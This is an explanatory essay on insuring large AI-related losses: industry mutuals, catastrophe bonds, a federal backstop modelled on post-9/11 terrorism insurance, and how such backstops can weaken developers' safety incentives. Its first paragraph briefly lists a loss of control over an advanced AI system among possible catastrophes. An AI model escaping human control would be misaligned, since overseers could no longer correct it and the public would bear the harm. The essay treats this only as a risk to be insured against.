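They think large companies could buy billions of dollars of cover for ordinary AI failures by 2030 if insurers share data and agree on standards. They expect private insurers to offer limited cover for catastrophes with losses below roughly $50 billion, such as a failure at a major supplier, and almost none for larger ones, which could include a terrorist attack with an AI-designed pathogen or a loss of control over an advanced system. For comparison, they estimate American losses at about $150 billion from the September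 11 attacks and $20 trillion from COVID-19.

For these larger losses, they suggest combining three sources of money. One is a mutual, a non-profit insurer that its customers own. The leading AI developers would insure each other, which would give them a reason to watch each other, as under the shared-liability proposal. American nuclear operators set up a similar arrangement after Three Mile Island, with regular inspections and lower premiums for plants that did well. Serious incidents then fell sharply, though regulation and technology also changed.

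An AI mutual would be a weak way to spread losses, though its inspections might be more useful than its funds. It might have only about five members, and if the tail exponent is below 1, such a small pool could increase each member's chance of ruin. A catastrophe could also cut the value of every AI company just when the mutual needed their money.

Another source is catastrophe bonds. Investors put money into a trust and receive high interest. If a defined catastrophe happens, they lose some or all of the money, which goes to pay claims. The full amount is in the trust from the start, so the investors cannot fail to pay.

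That security is expensive. To cover the top layer in the earlier table, investors would have to set aside $900 million against an expected loss of about $4 million a year. If they wanted 4 percentage points more than a safe investment pays, the cover would cost $36 million a year, more than eight times the expected loss. Trout and colleagues say catastrophe bonds supply only about 0.5% of cover in the cyber market. Some researchers hope to infer investors' estimates of the risk from bond prices, but investors know much less about an AI system than its developer does.

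The government would cover the remaining losses. In return, it could require security measures, disclosure and a premium. It could also run classified tests of AI models, which no private company could do, and give insurers summaries of the results. The closest precedent the proposal cites is the Price-Anderson Act for nuclear power, although that Act leaves Congress to decide on payments above the industry's share.

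### Terrorism insurance after 9/11

Before the attacks of September 11, 2001, American property policies generally covered terrorism without charging for it, much as older policies now cover AI. The attacks destroyed about $42 billion of property in 2026 dollars, and insurers then excluded terrorism from new policies. Major construction projects stopped because banks had made insurance a condition of their loans, and airlines could not fly without cover.

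Congress responded in 2002 with a federal backstop, now called the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program. Under the terms it set in 2019, each insurer first pays losses up to 20% of its annual premiums for the covered kinds of insurance. The government then pays 80% of the rest if the industry's total losses exceed $200 million. An insurer with $1 billion in those premiums and $700 million in losses would pay $300 million, and the government would pay $400 million. Trout and colleagues credit the programme with bringing private insurers back into the market.

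They fear that an AI disaster could set off a similar retreat, and that direct damage of about $100 billion could lead to several trillion dollars in lost output. That estimate draws on scenarios for large cyberattacks and is very uncertain. Even for 2001, it is hard to isolate the effect of insurance, because people also travelled and spent less out of fear.

The comparison with terrorism insurance is weaker on prevention. The owner of an office tower can do little to stop terrorists from planning an attack, so cheap insurance for the owner barely changes the risk of one. An AI developer decides how to train, test and release its models, and those choices could greatly change the risk of harm.

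### Do backstops weaken prevention?

Moral hazard is the tendency to take less care when someone else will pay. Suppose a developer with $100 billion in assets has a 0.1% chance a year of causing a $1 trillion disaster. It can lose only its assets, so its expected liability is $100 million a year. A safety measure that costs $40 million a year and halves the risk would save the company $50 million a year, so it adopts the measure. Now suppose the government agrees to cover losses above $50 billion at no charge. The company's expected liability falls to $50 million a year and the measure would save it only $25 million, so it drops the measure.

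If the backstop began at $100 billion instead, the company's incentive would not change, because it could never have paid more than that. A free backstop therefore weakens the incentive most when it begins below what the company could pay. Trout and colleagues call the terrorism programme a "straight subsidy" and cite evidence that it has created moral hazard. The government charges insurers nothing in advance, but it can later recover some of its payments through a surcharge on policies.

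The problem would remain even without a backstop, because companies know the government would almost certainly help victims and rescue important industries after a trillion-dollar disaster. A formal scheme at least lets the government set conditions and collect money beforehand.

A premium that reflected the risk could restore the incentive. In the example, the government's expected cost with a backstop above $50 billion is $950 million a year. If the government charged that amount as a premium and halved it for a company that halved the risk, the safety measure would save the company $500 million a year in premiums and expected liability. But the result depends on the estimated probability of disaster. If officials and the company both estimated it at 1 in 100,000, the measure would appear to save only $5 million a year, and the company would again drop it.

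It is therefore probably safer to make public cover conditional on inspections and minimum security requirements than on a premium alone, because an inspector can check whether a company meets the requirements without knowing which estimate is right.
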